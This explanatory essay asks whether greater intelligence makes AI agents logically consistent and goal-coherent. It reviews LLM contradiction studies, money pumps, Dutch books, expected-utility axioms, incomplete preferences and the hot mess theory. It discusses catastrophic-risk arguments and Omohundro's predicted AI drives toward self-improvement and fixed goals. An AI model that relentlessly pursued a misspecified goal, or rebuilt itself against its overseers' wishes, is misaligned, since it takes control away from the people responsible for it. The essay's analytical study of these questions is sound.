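# Does high intelligence make an artificial agent logically consistent and rational?

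## What intelligence, consistency and rational behaviour mean

Intelligence, logical consistency and rational behaviour are separate properties that many people expect to find together. Psychologists have studied this expectation in people for decades by comparing intelligence test scores with performance on problems in logic, probability and decision making. In artificial intelligence (AI), the corresponding assumption is that a very capable future machine will hold beliefs that fit together and will pursue its goals without working against itself. Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher who doubts this assumption, points out that a well-known argument for catastrophic risk depends on it, because the machine in that argument pursues one slightly wrong goal with complete persistence. The dispute is partly about the evidence and partly about the meanings of "intelligent", "coherent"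 and "rational", each of which has several senses.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows why these different senses matter. It is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word and writes by repeating this prediction. It is also a reasoning model, meaning its developers trained it further to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave R1 the 77 questions of an American law school admission test from April 2025, which appeared after the model's training data ended. R1 answered every question correctly under two of three wordings of the instructions and missed one question under the third. The top score on the test is 180, and the median among people admitted to Harvard Law School is 174.

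R1 also contradicts itself on much easier questions. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, put 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions to R1 and other models. One question in each pair was whether X exceeds Y in some respect, and the other, put separately, was whether Y exceeds X. In 0.37% of the pairs, or about 18, R1 favoured "yes" or "no" so strongly that it tended to give the same answer to both questions. The clearest example comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it answered no in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the published attempt it correctly argued that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it contradicted that answer by saying no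 in 126 of 200 attempts, and this time it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

### Intelligence in people and in machines

Psychologists usually measure intelligence through the general intelligence factor, or *g*. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing visual patterns. Charles Spearman reported this pattern over a century ago, and *g* is the statistical factor that accounts for it. A correlation coefficient measures the strength of such a link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two scores rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to 9%.

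An IQ score compares a person with other people, with the average set at 100, so it is a poor measure for machines, whose abilities can differ by orders of magnitude. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for an absolute measure. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, found that most of them involve success at some goal in surroundings the individual does not fully know, and summarised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

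Their formal version treats an agent as a rule, π, that chooses an action from everything the agent has seen so far. An environment, μ, responds to each action with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a dollar when it is right. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of this value over every environment that a computer could simulate:

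Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit of length halves an environment's weight, so success in simple environments counts most. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and success in decision making but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit, which makes it hard to base a test on the measure.

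AI researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Scores on different benchmarks correlate, much as human test scores do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks across 156 language models and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found a mean correlation of 0.82 between benchmarks, although a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge hardly correlated (0.04).

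The resemblance to human *g* is suggestive, but its cause may be different. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models in which a "comprehension" factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of adjustable parameters. Benchmark scores may therefore correlate because larger models do better on every benchmark, even if no single ability lies behind the scores. A model with a high general score can also have gaps that would be odd in a person. People learn to add before they learn to write proofs, and the harder skill builds on the easier one. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) examines systems that help mathematicians find lemmas and improve proofs but make mistakes when they add whole numbers.

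### The properties that go by the name of coherence

An agent is logically consistent if its beliefs can all be true together, and so can its answers. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) applies this test to a single response. It defines two claims as contradictory if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and both still stand at the end of the response. For example, a response fails if it counts six circles in an image and then lists three on the left and four on the right, unless it withdraws the first count.

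Separate answers can also contradict each other. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 simple logic questions and reworded each one four times, for instance by adding a double negation. A model that says yes to "Is it true that cats are mammals?" must also say yes when asked whether it is false that cats are not mammals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, without extended reasoning, answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but got all five versions right for only 86.6% of them. Because this measure counts only correct answers, a model whose answers were all wrong but consistent with each other would fail. Logical consistency alone does not require truth, so someone who believes that the Earth is flat and accepts everything that follows from this is consistent.

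Degrees of belief are probabilistically coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance breaks those laws, because the two chances must add up to 100%. She may still be logically consistent, since she has never asserted both that it will rain and that it will not. As Andrews (2026) sets out in *Revealed Rationality*, Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a person's stated probabilities fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can construct a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that loses the person money whatever happens. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, like those of a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every day in the Sahara.

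Preference coherence concerns an agent's wants rather than its beliefs. An agent has it if its preferences obey stated axioms. The best-known axiom rules out cycles, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. A trader can exploit such a cycle with a money pump, a series of swaps that leaves the agent with less than it started with. A gambler who knows the exact odds of every game, and so has coherent probabilities, could still have cyclical preferences among drinks. Economists test for preference coherence in records of purchases. They use the idea of a utility function, a numerical scale of how much a shopper values each bundle of goods. Andrews describes Sydney Afriat's theorem that a shopper's choices at varying prices could have come from maximising a single utility function if and only if they satisfy a condition called GARP, which rules out similar cycles in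 the preferences that the purchases reveal.

Andrews adds that an agent can have coherent probabilities and coherent preferences and still fail to combine them. Suppose a man thinks rain is 90% likely and would much rather carry an umbrella than get wet, but leaves the umbrella at home. His beliefs and preferences are each coherent, but his action fails to maximise expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

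Single-goal coherence is the degree to which an agent's behaviour can be described as the pursuit of one fixed goal. The argument about catastrophic risk concerns this property. Sohl-Dickstein asked researchers to rank the coherence of animals, people, institutions and machine-learning models by how well their behaviour could be explained as an attempt to "optimize a single fixed utility function". The raters disagreed widely, and he suspects they interpreted the question differently. Coherent preferences at one moment do not guarantee a single goal over time. For example, a diner who ranks every dish on the menu without a cycle on Monday, and follows a different ranking without a cycle on Tuesday, has coherent preferences on both days but no fixed goal across them.

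Sample-to-sample consistency is the degree to which a model takes the same position each time it is asked the same question. Answers can vary because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software then picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities, a process called sampling. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about computer security to several models ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently and Claude 4.7 answered 92.2%, by a lenient standard that only required the ten answers to support each other more often than not. When asked whether the web protocol HTTPS makes a site safe, Claude 4.7 said in one attempt that it guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain, and in another that it guarantees only encryption.

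A program that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly repeatable. So is one that answers "yes" to everything, even though it contradicts itself by agreeing both that the river lies south of the salt flat and that the salt flat lies south of the river. A related measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts.

### Rational belief, rational action and good goals

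Psychologists distinguish two kinds of rationality. As Stanovich and West (2014) define them in *What intelligence tests miss*, people are epistemically rational when their beliefs fit the available evidence, and instrumentally rational when they act appropriately given their beliefs and goals. Consistency is only part of each. Stanovich and West list incoherent probability assessments among the failures of rational belief, and preferences that change with the wording of a choice among the failures of rational action. But the forecaster in the Sahara has coherent beliefs that ignore the evidence, and a patient who takes a useless medicine on a trusted doctor's advice may be acting sensibly on a false belief.

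Rational action also differs from success. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or No?". The player gets each note by saying "yes", until the thirteenth, when the player is shot for saying it. An intelligent player who has learned the pattern says "yes" and dies, while a less intelligent player who missed it might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter judge an agent by whether it chooses the action most likely to succeed given what it knows. Their formula averages over many environments so that a single piece of luck has little effect.

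An agent can be intelligent, consistent and rational in these senses without having good goals. A careful poisoner, for example, may reason without contradiction. Andrews points out that an AI model that passes every test of coherent choice behaves as if it had well-defined beliefs and a well-defined objective, but both could be terrible.

### Four readings of "intelligence entails consistency"

The claim that high intelligence makes an agent rational may be true by definition. David Wechsler, whose intelligence tests remain in wide use, defined intelligence partly as the ability to "think rationally", so by his definition a highly intelligent person cannot be irrational. Legg and Hutter's measure comes close to making the claim true for rational action, because the agent with the highest possible score is by construction the one that chooses best on average. The measure implies much less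 about agents with middling scores. It also doesn't require any particular mental capacity, since Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities produce success. A definition is not evidence of how a real system will behave. Stanovich and West observe that many definitions of intelligence include good decision making, while the items on intelligence tests bear no resemblance to measures of it, and they conclude that science gains nothing from fusing the two concepts. Even when a person or model has a high test score, consistency therefore has to be checked separately.

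The claim can also be read as a provable one. Theorems such as de Finetti's and Afriat's have the right form, but they contain no term for intelligence. De Finetti's theorem connects coherent probabilities with safety from a certain kind of loss, however intelligent the agent is. To conclude that sufficiently intelligent agents will have coherent probabilities, one needs the further premise that they will avoid such losses, and most of the philosophical argument concerns that premise.

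As a statistical tendency, the claim means only that more intelligent agents are more consistent on average, which allows for exceptions. R1's contradictions are compatible with a strong tendency, particularly as they were rare, although they refute the view that a system able to answer a whole law school admission test will never contradict itself. A real tendency can also be weak. Stanovich and West put the correlation between intelligence and performance on various probabilistic and scientific reasoning tasks at roughly 0.20 to 0.35. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two have in common, between 4% and 12%. The tendency may also reflect a confound, such as schooling in people or size in models.

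Finally, consistency may result from training and selection, in which case it depends on what a developer, a school or an evolutionary environment rewards. Two equally capable systems could then differ in consistency, as two OpenAI models with nearly equal accuracy did in Gu and Chen's results. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly and o4-mini answered 98.6%, but GPT-5.4-mini got every version right for 60.3% of the questions and o4-mini for 96.9%. Part of the gap comes from how the models were run, because GPT-5.4-mini reached 85.4% when Gu and Chen switched on its extended reasoning. They leave open how much of the rest comes from training. Training for another goal can also improve consistency. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, not for consistency, and found that its probabilities contradicted one another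 less.

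## The case that intelligence brings consistency

The main argument that intelligence brings consistency is that an intelligent agent would avoid losses such as those from a Dutch book. Inconsistency wastes things the agent itself wants, so an agent that can notice the waste and change its own reasoning would remove the inconsistency.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody deliberately counteracts them. A system that seeks a goal has a reason to study and improve itself, because a better version would achieve more of the goal. A system that can improve itself then has a reason to work out its exact goals, express them as a utility function, and act more like the rational agent in economics textbooks. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI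 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), which presents the same ideas, Omohundro counts a system as exploited when it loses resources "with no compensating benefit, according to its own values". Because this definition depends on the system's own values, a machine with strange goals has as much reason to avoid exploitation as one with ordinary goals.

Yudkowsky (2017) developed the argument in more detail in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, expects a capable machine to look coherent to people even if it contains no explicit utility function. He accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argues that if a machine's remaining mistakes are too subtle for people to detect, it may still make sense for them to think of it as coherent.

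### How inconsistency costs an agent

The simplest example is a money pump against a drinker with the cycle of preferences described earlier (tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea). Suppose she will pay $1 to trade any drink for one she prefers. She starts with a glass of juice and $10. A trader offers her coffee for the juice plus $1, and she accepts because she prefers coffee. He then offers tea for the coffee plus $1, and she accepts again. Finally, he offers juice for the tea plus $1, and she accepts. She now has the juice she started with and only $7, and her preferences give her no reason to refuse the same trades again.

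Someone with a consistent ranking would avoid this loop. If she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, she would pay $2 to move from juice to tea and then stop, because she would have her favourite drink. Any other consistent ranking would also prevent the loop, so the argument gives no reason to prefer tea to juice. It only counts against holding all three of the original preferences together.

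A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities in the way a money pump exploits inconsistent preferences. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. She values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at 60 cents too. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had set both probabilities at 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents and collected $1. She can avoid a sure loss both as a buyer and as a seller only if her two probabilities add up to exactly 1.

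Yudkowsky extends the method to conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another happens. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.6, a late train a probability of 0.7 if it rains, and both events a probability of 0.2. The last figure should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The bookmaker sells her ten $1 tickets on rain for $6 and ten on a late train for $7, with a refund on the train tickets if it stays dry. He also buys ten tickets on both events from her for $2. If it stays dry, he makes $4. If it rains, he makes $1, whether or not the train is late.

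These examples assume that the forecaster will buy and sell at the same price and that each dollar matters equally to her. Yudkowsky concedes that no sensible person offers to trade with anyone on these terms, because people who know more will take whichever side is profitable. He treats Dutch books as shorthand for a longer argument, which assumes only that the agent prefers more of something to less.

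### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out what it takes for someone to choose consistently among lotteries, meaning gambles with known probabilities. The philosopher Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out their four axioms, which apply to all lotteries X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or likes Y at least as much as X. If both hold, it is indifferent between them.
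- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between X and Z is worse than Y.

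The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them. The agent then prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome x₁, and so on. The utilities come from a person's preferences. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice, and we set the utility of tea at 1 and that of juice at 0. If she is indifferent between coffee for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of juice, then coffee has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer, but the relative distances between utilities indicate which risks she will take.

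Many people's choices violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky describes an adapted version of an experiment known as the Allais paradox. Most people would rather have $1 million for certain than a 90% chance of $5 million. Most people would also rather have a 45% chance of $5 million than a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both preferences. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, the preference for certainty requires

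u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million),

and the preference for the 45% chance requires

0.45 × u($5 million) > 0.5 × u($1 million).

Doubling both sides of the second inequality gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky turns this pattern into a money pump. A switch has two settings, A for a certain $1 million and B for a 90% chance of $5 million. It starts at A, and in one minute a coin toss will decide whether the person plays at all. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million. She prefers B at those odds, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. The coin then lands in her favour, which makes the $1 million certain again under A. She now prefers A, so she pays another penny to move the switch back. She has spent two pennies and the switch is where it started.

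The theorem shows that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they can be represented as maximising expected utility. It does not show that traders can exploit an agent that violates the axioms, so anyone who wants to show that capable agents maximise expected utility needs a separate argument for each axiom. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Gustafsson claims to give compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his own examples are intuitive arguments, not proofs.

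### Whether maximising utility rules anything out

Knowing that a machine satisfies every axiom might help very little in predicting what it would do. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a 2018 post called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the exact history of twitches it produces and 0 to every other history. Such a function exists for any behaviour, so the fact that a machine maximises some utility function does not imply that it pursues a goal in the ordinary sense.

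Grace (2021), in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates Shah's argument and compares the twitching robot to an airline passenger. A passenger who flies abroad and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not money-pumped her, because she wanted the trip. Likewise, the drinker who pays $3 to get back to her juice might enjoy swapping drinks.

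Shah's construction depends on a utility function over complete histories. The money pump relies on a narrower assumption, that the drinker cares only about which drink she ends up with and how much money she has left. Yudkowsky makes assumptions of this kind openly, such as that a person trading fruit wants more fruit. Under such assumptions, coherence rules out a great deal of behaviour. But the theorem doesn't supply assumptions about what an agent wants, so applying the argument to a future AI requires a separate reason to think the AI will care about outcomes such as money, territory or solved problems. The way developers train AI may provide one.

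Grace nevertheless thinks that coherence arguments imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour. If an agent already wants certain outcomes and loses some of them by working against itself, it has a reason to change, because it would do better by its own standards. It may still fail to notice the problem or be unable to fix it. This is close to Omohundro's original claim, since he allowed that designers could counteract a drive. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) adds that the force acts only on entities with preferences that their own choices might frustrate. A pocket calculator has no such preferences, so incoherence could not leave it worse off.

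### Agents without complete preferences

Thornley disputes the argument's usual first premise, which is that, according to certain theorems, any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems people cite and found that none establishes this premise. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses but constrain only degrees of belief. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument for expected utility, connects undominated policies with expected utility but assumes complete and transitive preferences.

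Completeness requires more than the ability to choose between any two options, because an agent with incomplete preferences can still pick one at random. Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it is indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg should make it prefer the egg, just as an extra dollar would settle a choice between two piles of ten dollars. If it still has no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

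Ruth Chang, another philosopher, suggested a money pump against such agents. The agent owns the egg. A trader offers the album for it, and later offers to return the egg for the album plus a dollar. The agent prefers the egg to the egg minus a dollar, but has no preference between the album and either of these. It might therefore accept both offers and pay a dollar for its own egg, even though it knew about both in advance.

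The agent may make these swaps, but its preferences don't require it to. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once the agent has given up the egg, it can't accept the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. It gives up nothing by its own standards, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album. Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from the last choice to the first. He adds that if the agent loses because it did not foresee an offer, the fault may lie in its knowledge rather than its preferences.

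An agent that swapped only for something it strictly preferred would refuse the album and keep its egg, which avoids Chang's pump. But if the second offer were the egg plus a dollar, the agent would lose the chance of the dollar by refusing the album. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents*, presented a case of this kind and concluded that an agent that never plays a dominated strategy must maximise utility. Thornley replied that they had considered only this rule for swapping.

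Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gave a rule that handles both cases. At each step, the agent looks ahead, finds the plans acceptable to it, and picks one that was not worse than another of those plans at an earlier stage. When the second offer is the egg minus a dollar, the agent ends up with the egg or the album. When the second offer is the egg plus a dollar, keeping only the egg is worse than getting the egg and the dollar, so the agent ends up with the album or with the egg and the dollar. Petersen proved that an agent that follows this rule and reasons backwards from its last choice never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

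An agent that follows such a rule might gradually come to behave as if its preferences were complete, so the gaps in its preferences would not matter in practice. Petersen argues that this does not happen if the agent knows which choices it may face. For an agent that meets options it had never considered, he proved limits on how far the gaps can close. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one reader objected that the rule only makes the change happen at the start, because the agent picks a plan when it is switched on and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete.

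Petersen anticipates this point with the example of a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have set off towards the water. As the reader says, a complete ranking could explain everything the mule does afterwards, but Petersen is right that it would not predict what a second mule would do. This difference matters in practice to Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that let people switch them off.

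A critic in the discussion of Thornley's essay answered him with a small theorem. Suppose an agent puts a price on every move from one state of the world to another, and no round trip ever costs it money. If it would pay to move from state 1 to state 2, and pay again to move from state 2 to state 3, it must demand money to return to state 1, since otherwise it could be money-pumped. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The critic granted that pricing every move already assumes completeness. The two agreed about the mathematics and mostly disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious error or had only left an assumption unstated.

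Thornley and Petersen show that a capable AI with incomplete preferences could avoid sure losses. This removes one reason to expect a capable AI to have complete preferences, but it doesn't make incomplete preferences likely.

### Independence and continuity

*On The Independence Axiom*, part of a new exchange about the axiom in March 2026, examines a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. He showed that independence follows from two assumptions about choices made in stages: the agent carries out the plans it makes, and at each stage it considers only what is still possible. The essay points out that an agent can satisfy the first assumption without the second. Yudkowsky's chooser would then pay one penny to move the switch to B and refuse to move it back after the coin toss, because B was part of the best overall plan. Edward McClennen developed this policy in 1990 and called it resolute choice.

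Thornley replied with a dilemma from Gustafsson's book. When the coin has landed and the chooser refuses to move the switch back, she may still prefer the certain million, in which case she is acting against her own preference. Or she may have changed her preference to fit the plan, but then she has abandoned the pattern of preferences that resolute choice was meant to defend. The essay's author answered that an agent can have stable preferences about a whole course of events, including the branches that did not occur, and so never faces this conflict. Another reader found this unsatisfying because an agent that refuses the better option in its present situation is giving up a gain, which was the original complaint against agents that can be money-pumped.

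The author did concede a point about a different policy, sophisticated choice, in which the agent predicts its own changes of mind and plans around them. If somebody offers to lock the switch at B for a fee, a sophisticated chooser may pay because she expects to move it back otherwise, although a person who kept to her plan could have stayed at B for free. Thornley pointed out that paying for something one could have kept for free counts as being money-pumped on the usual definition, and the author added a correction to the essay.

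Thornley also suggested that the Allais choices may not violate independence. Winning nothing after giving up a certain million is more disappointing than winning nothing in a gamble that was likely to fail. If the disappointment counts as part of the outcome, the two ways of winning nothing are different outcomes, and a utility function can accommodate both choices. The essay's author objected that one could excuse any choice this way, so the axiom would rule nothing out. Shah's twitching robot raises the same problem, because the axioms constrain behaviour only if there are limits on what counts as an outcome.

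Other work gives independence partial support. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* begins with a coin toss that sends a traveller to one of two countries. Adding spending money to one trip should make the whole gamble better. One argument supports a version of independence using only minimal assumptions, but the versions strong enough for the standard theorem need notably stronger assumptions.

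Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, anyone who either avoids or seeks unknown odds is open to a money pump. Many people avoid unknown odds. For example, if an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture, most people would rather bet on red than on black, although their best estimate of the chance may be one third for each colour. *On The Independence Axiom* defends this preference as rational.

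Continuity has the weakest support. Imagine someone who prefers a good holiday to a dull one and a dull one to torture, and who would take the dull holiday over any gamble between the good one and torture, however small the risk of torture. If she still prefers a good holiday minus a penny to a dull one, she will pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of torture, or even a one-in-a-billion risk. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) uses this kind of reasoning to show the consequences of violating continuity. Her behaviour may look foolish, but each payment reduces her risk, so she never suffers a sure loss. Bales adds that an AI designed to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it regarded the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

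### Whether a capable AI would remove its inconsistencies

The argument from exploitation therefore supports some axioms better than others. The rule against strict cycles, such as the drinker's, has the strongest support. The laws of probability have similar support for an agent that bets at its stated odds. Full transitivity, which also covers cases of indifference, is harder to defend, because Gustafsson's pumps for it assume that preferences are complete. His pumps for independence make the same assumption and also require an answer to resolute choice. No pump for continuity ends in a sure loss. An agent could satisfy every axiom that the argument clearly supports and still fail to maximise expected utility.

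Bales also examines the premise that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. The argument for it is that developers will try to make their systems competent, so they will keep and improve the most capable ones and drop the others. Losing resources for nothing makes a system less capable. According to Harris, who summarised the paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales rejects this premise, the claim that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and the claim that anyone could predict an AI's behaviour from knowing that it maximises expected utility. He suggests using several models of advanced AI, and sometimes asking what goals a system is likely to develop before asking how it makes decisions.

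Competition among systems can remove only the inconsistencies that put them at a disadvantage in the situations they meet. A system that would lose money on Yudkowsky's switch might go through years of training and use without encountering anything like it. If it could examine its own reasoning, as Omohundro imagined, it might find the flaw without losing any money, but it would still have to decide that the flaw was worth fixing.

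An agent with inconsistent preferences can suffer these losses even when no one is trying to exploit it. In an example of Omohundro's that Yudkowsky retells, someone prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky's most realistic case is a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three people. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives with less money. When each option costs little compared with his budget, he saves the most lives only if his choices are consistent with a single price per life, whether or not he thinks in those terms.

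The pressure towards consistency should therefore be strongest where an agent repeatedly divides a scarce resource among things it wants, because the waste then shows up in ordinary circumstances. It should be weaker for inconsistencies that only a contrived series of offers would reveal, although an adversary can look for those. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who observed that Dutch books and money pumps can exploit the inconsistencies of existing language models.

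## The case that intelligence and consistency come apart

The argument from exploitation depends on inconsistency being a flaw that an intelligent agent could repair. Sohl-Dickstein doubts that greater intelligence makes the repair easier, because he expects more intelligent systems to be harder to hold to one goal. Computer scientists have also proved that checking beliefs for contradictions can take an impossibly long time, so the repair may be difficult. Some philosophers and psychologists question whether inconsistency is always a flaw, and describe agents who reason well and still contradict themselves.

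### The hot mess theory

In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", according to which more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, meaning that their actions serve a single goal less consistently. His main example is people, who seem to be the most intelligent animals yet pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. He had a similar impression of the language models of the time. When one misbehaved, its behaviour depended on small details of the wording and on the random numbers used in sampling, and it was almost never pursuing some other clear goal.

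His general explanation is that complex systems are harder to control than simple ones. A thermostat can only switch the heating on or off, so it has few ways to act inconsistently, whereas a person can save money in the morning and gamble it away in the afternoon. Acting only to maximise one utility function is a very strong constraint, and each new ability gives a system more ways to violate it.

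*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, states this idea mathematically. It treats a language model as a dynamical system, meaning one whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Among all such systems, those that optimise a fixed objective have "measure zero", which roughly means that the chance of picking one at random is zero. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an essay from February 2026, includes a reply written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. The reply is that systems that produce grammatical English also have measure zero, but language models produce it because developers train them to, rather than picking systems at random.

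The reply is convincing, but it does not refute the weaker claim that single-goal coherence will not appear unless something in training produces it. Hägele and colleagues say that nobody should expect it "without considerable effort". The essay responds that AI companies are making that effort because they want systems that can solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein points out that training towards a fixed objective may not be enough, because a language model learns to predict text but is then used for other tasks, where it may be unclear what objective, if any, its behaviour serves.

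### The 2023 survey

Sohl-Dickstein had no objective measure of coherence that applied to both an ant and a government, so he asked people to judge it. Four volunteers listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in all. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One person both listed the organisms and ranked intelligence, so 14 people took part. All of them had or were working towards a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both.

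To avoid steering the result, he did not tell the raters his hypothesis, shuffled the list for each of them, and asked each to judge only one of the two properties, so that nobody would think about how the two were related. He then averaged the rankings. Within each category (living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models), the entities that one group of raters judged more intelligent were generally those that the other group judged less coherent.

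Comparisons between these categories are less reliable. The raters considered machine-learning models far less coherent than living creatures they judged equally intelligent. But at least one rater ranked every organisation as more intelligent than every individual person because organisations consist of people, and did not know how else to compare them.

Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and its results the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. His most serious caveat is that the raters largely agreed about intelligence but often disagreed about coherence. The average trend was larger than its margin of error, which suggests that the disagreement did not create it. But the average does not show what the raters meant by coherence. Some may have ranked entities by how simple their behaviour is and others by how rarely they sabotage themselves, in which case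 the average mixes the two.

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that intelligent entities may only look incoherent. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but seem less so, because it is more intelligent and an observer understands fewer of its actions. Coherence may also begin to rise with intelligence, reversing the trend, if sufficiently intelligent agents examine their own behaviour and make it more coherent, as Omohundro predicted. Sohl-Dickstein proposes watching for such a reversal, because intelligence and coherence rising together would be a warning sign.

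### What the raters may have been judging

Several readers of the post argued that the raters had judged simplicity. One imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat could learn to pull the lever, but the oak would do nothing. Most people would still find the oak more coherent, because a shorter description covers nearly everything it does. The survey's question about a fixed utility function may have encouraged raters to judge simplicity, since some such function fits any behaviour, even that of Shah's twitching robot. Raters therefore needed another standard to rank the entities, and simplicity is a natural choice.

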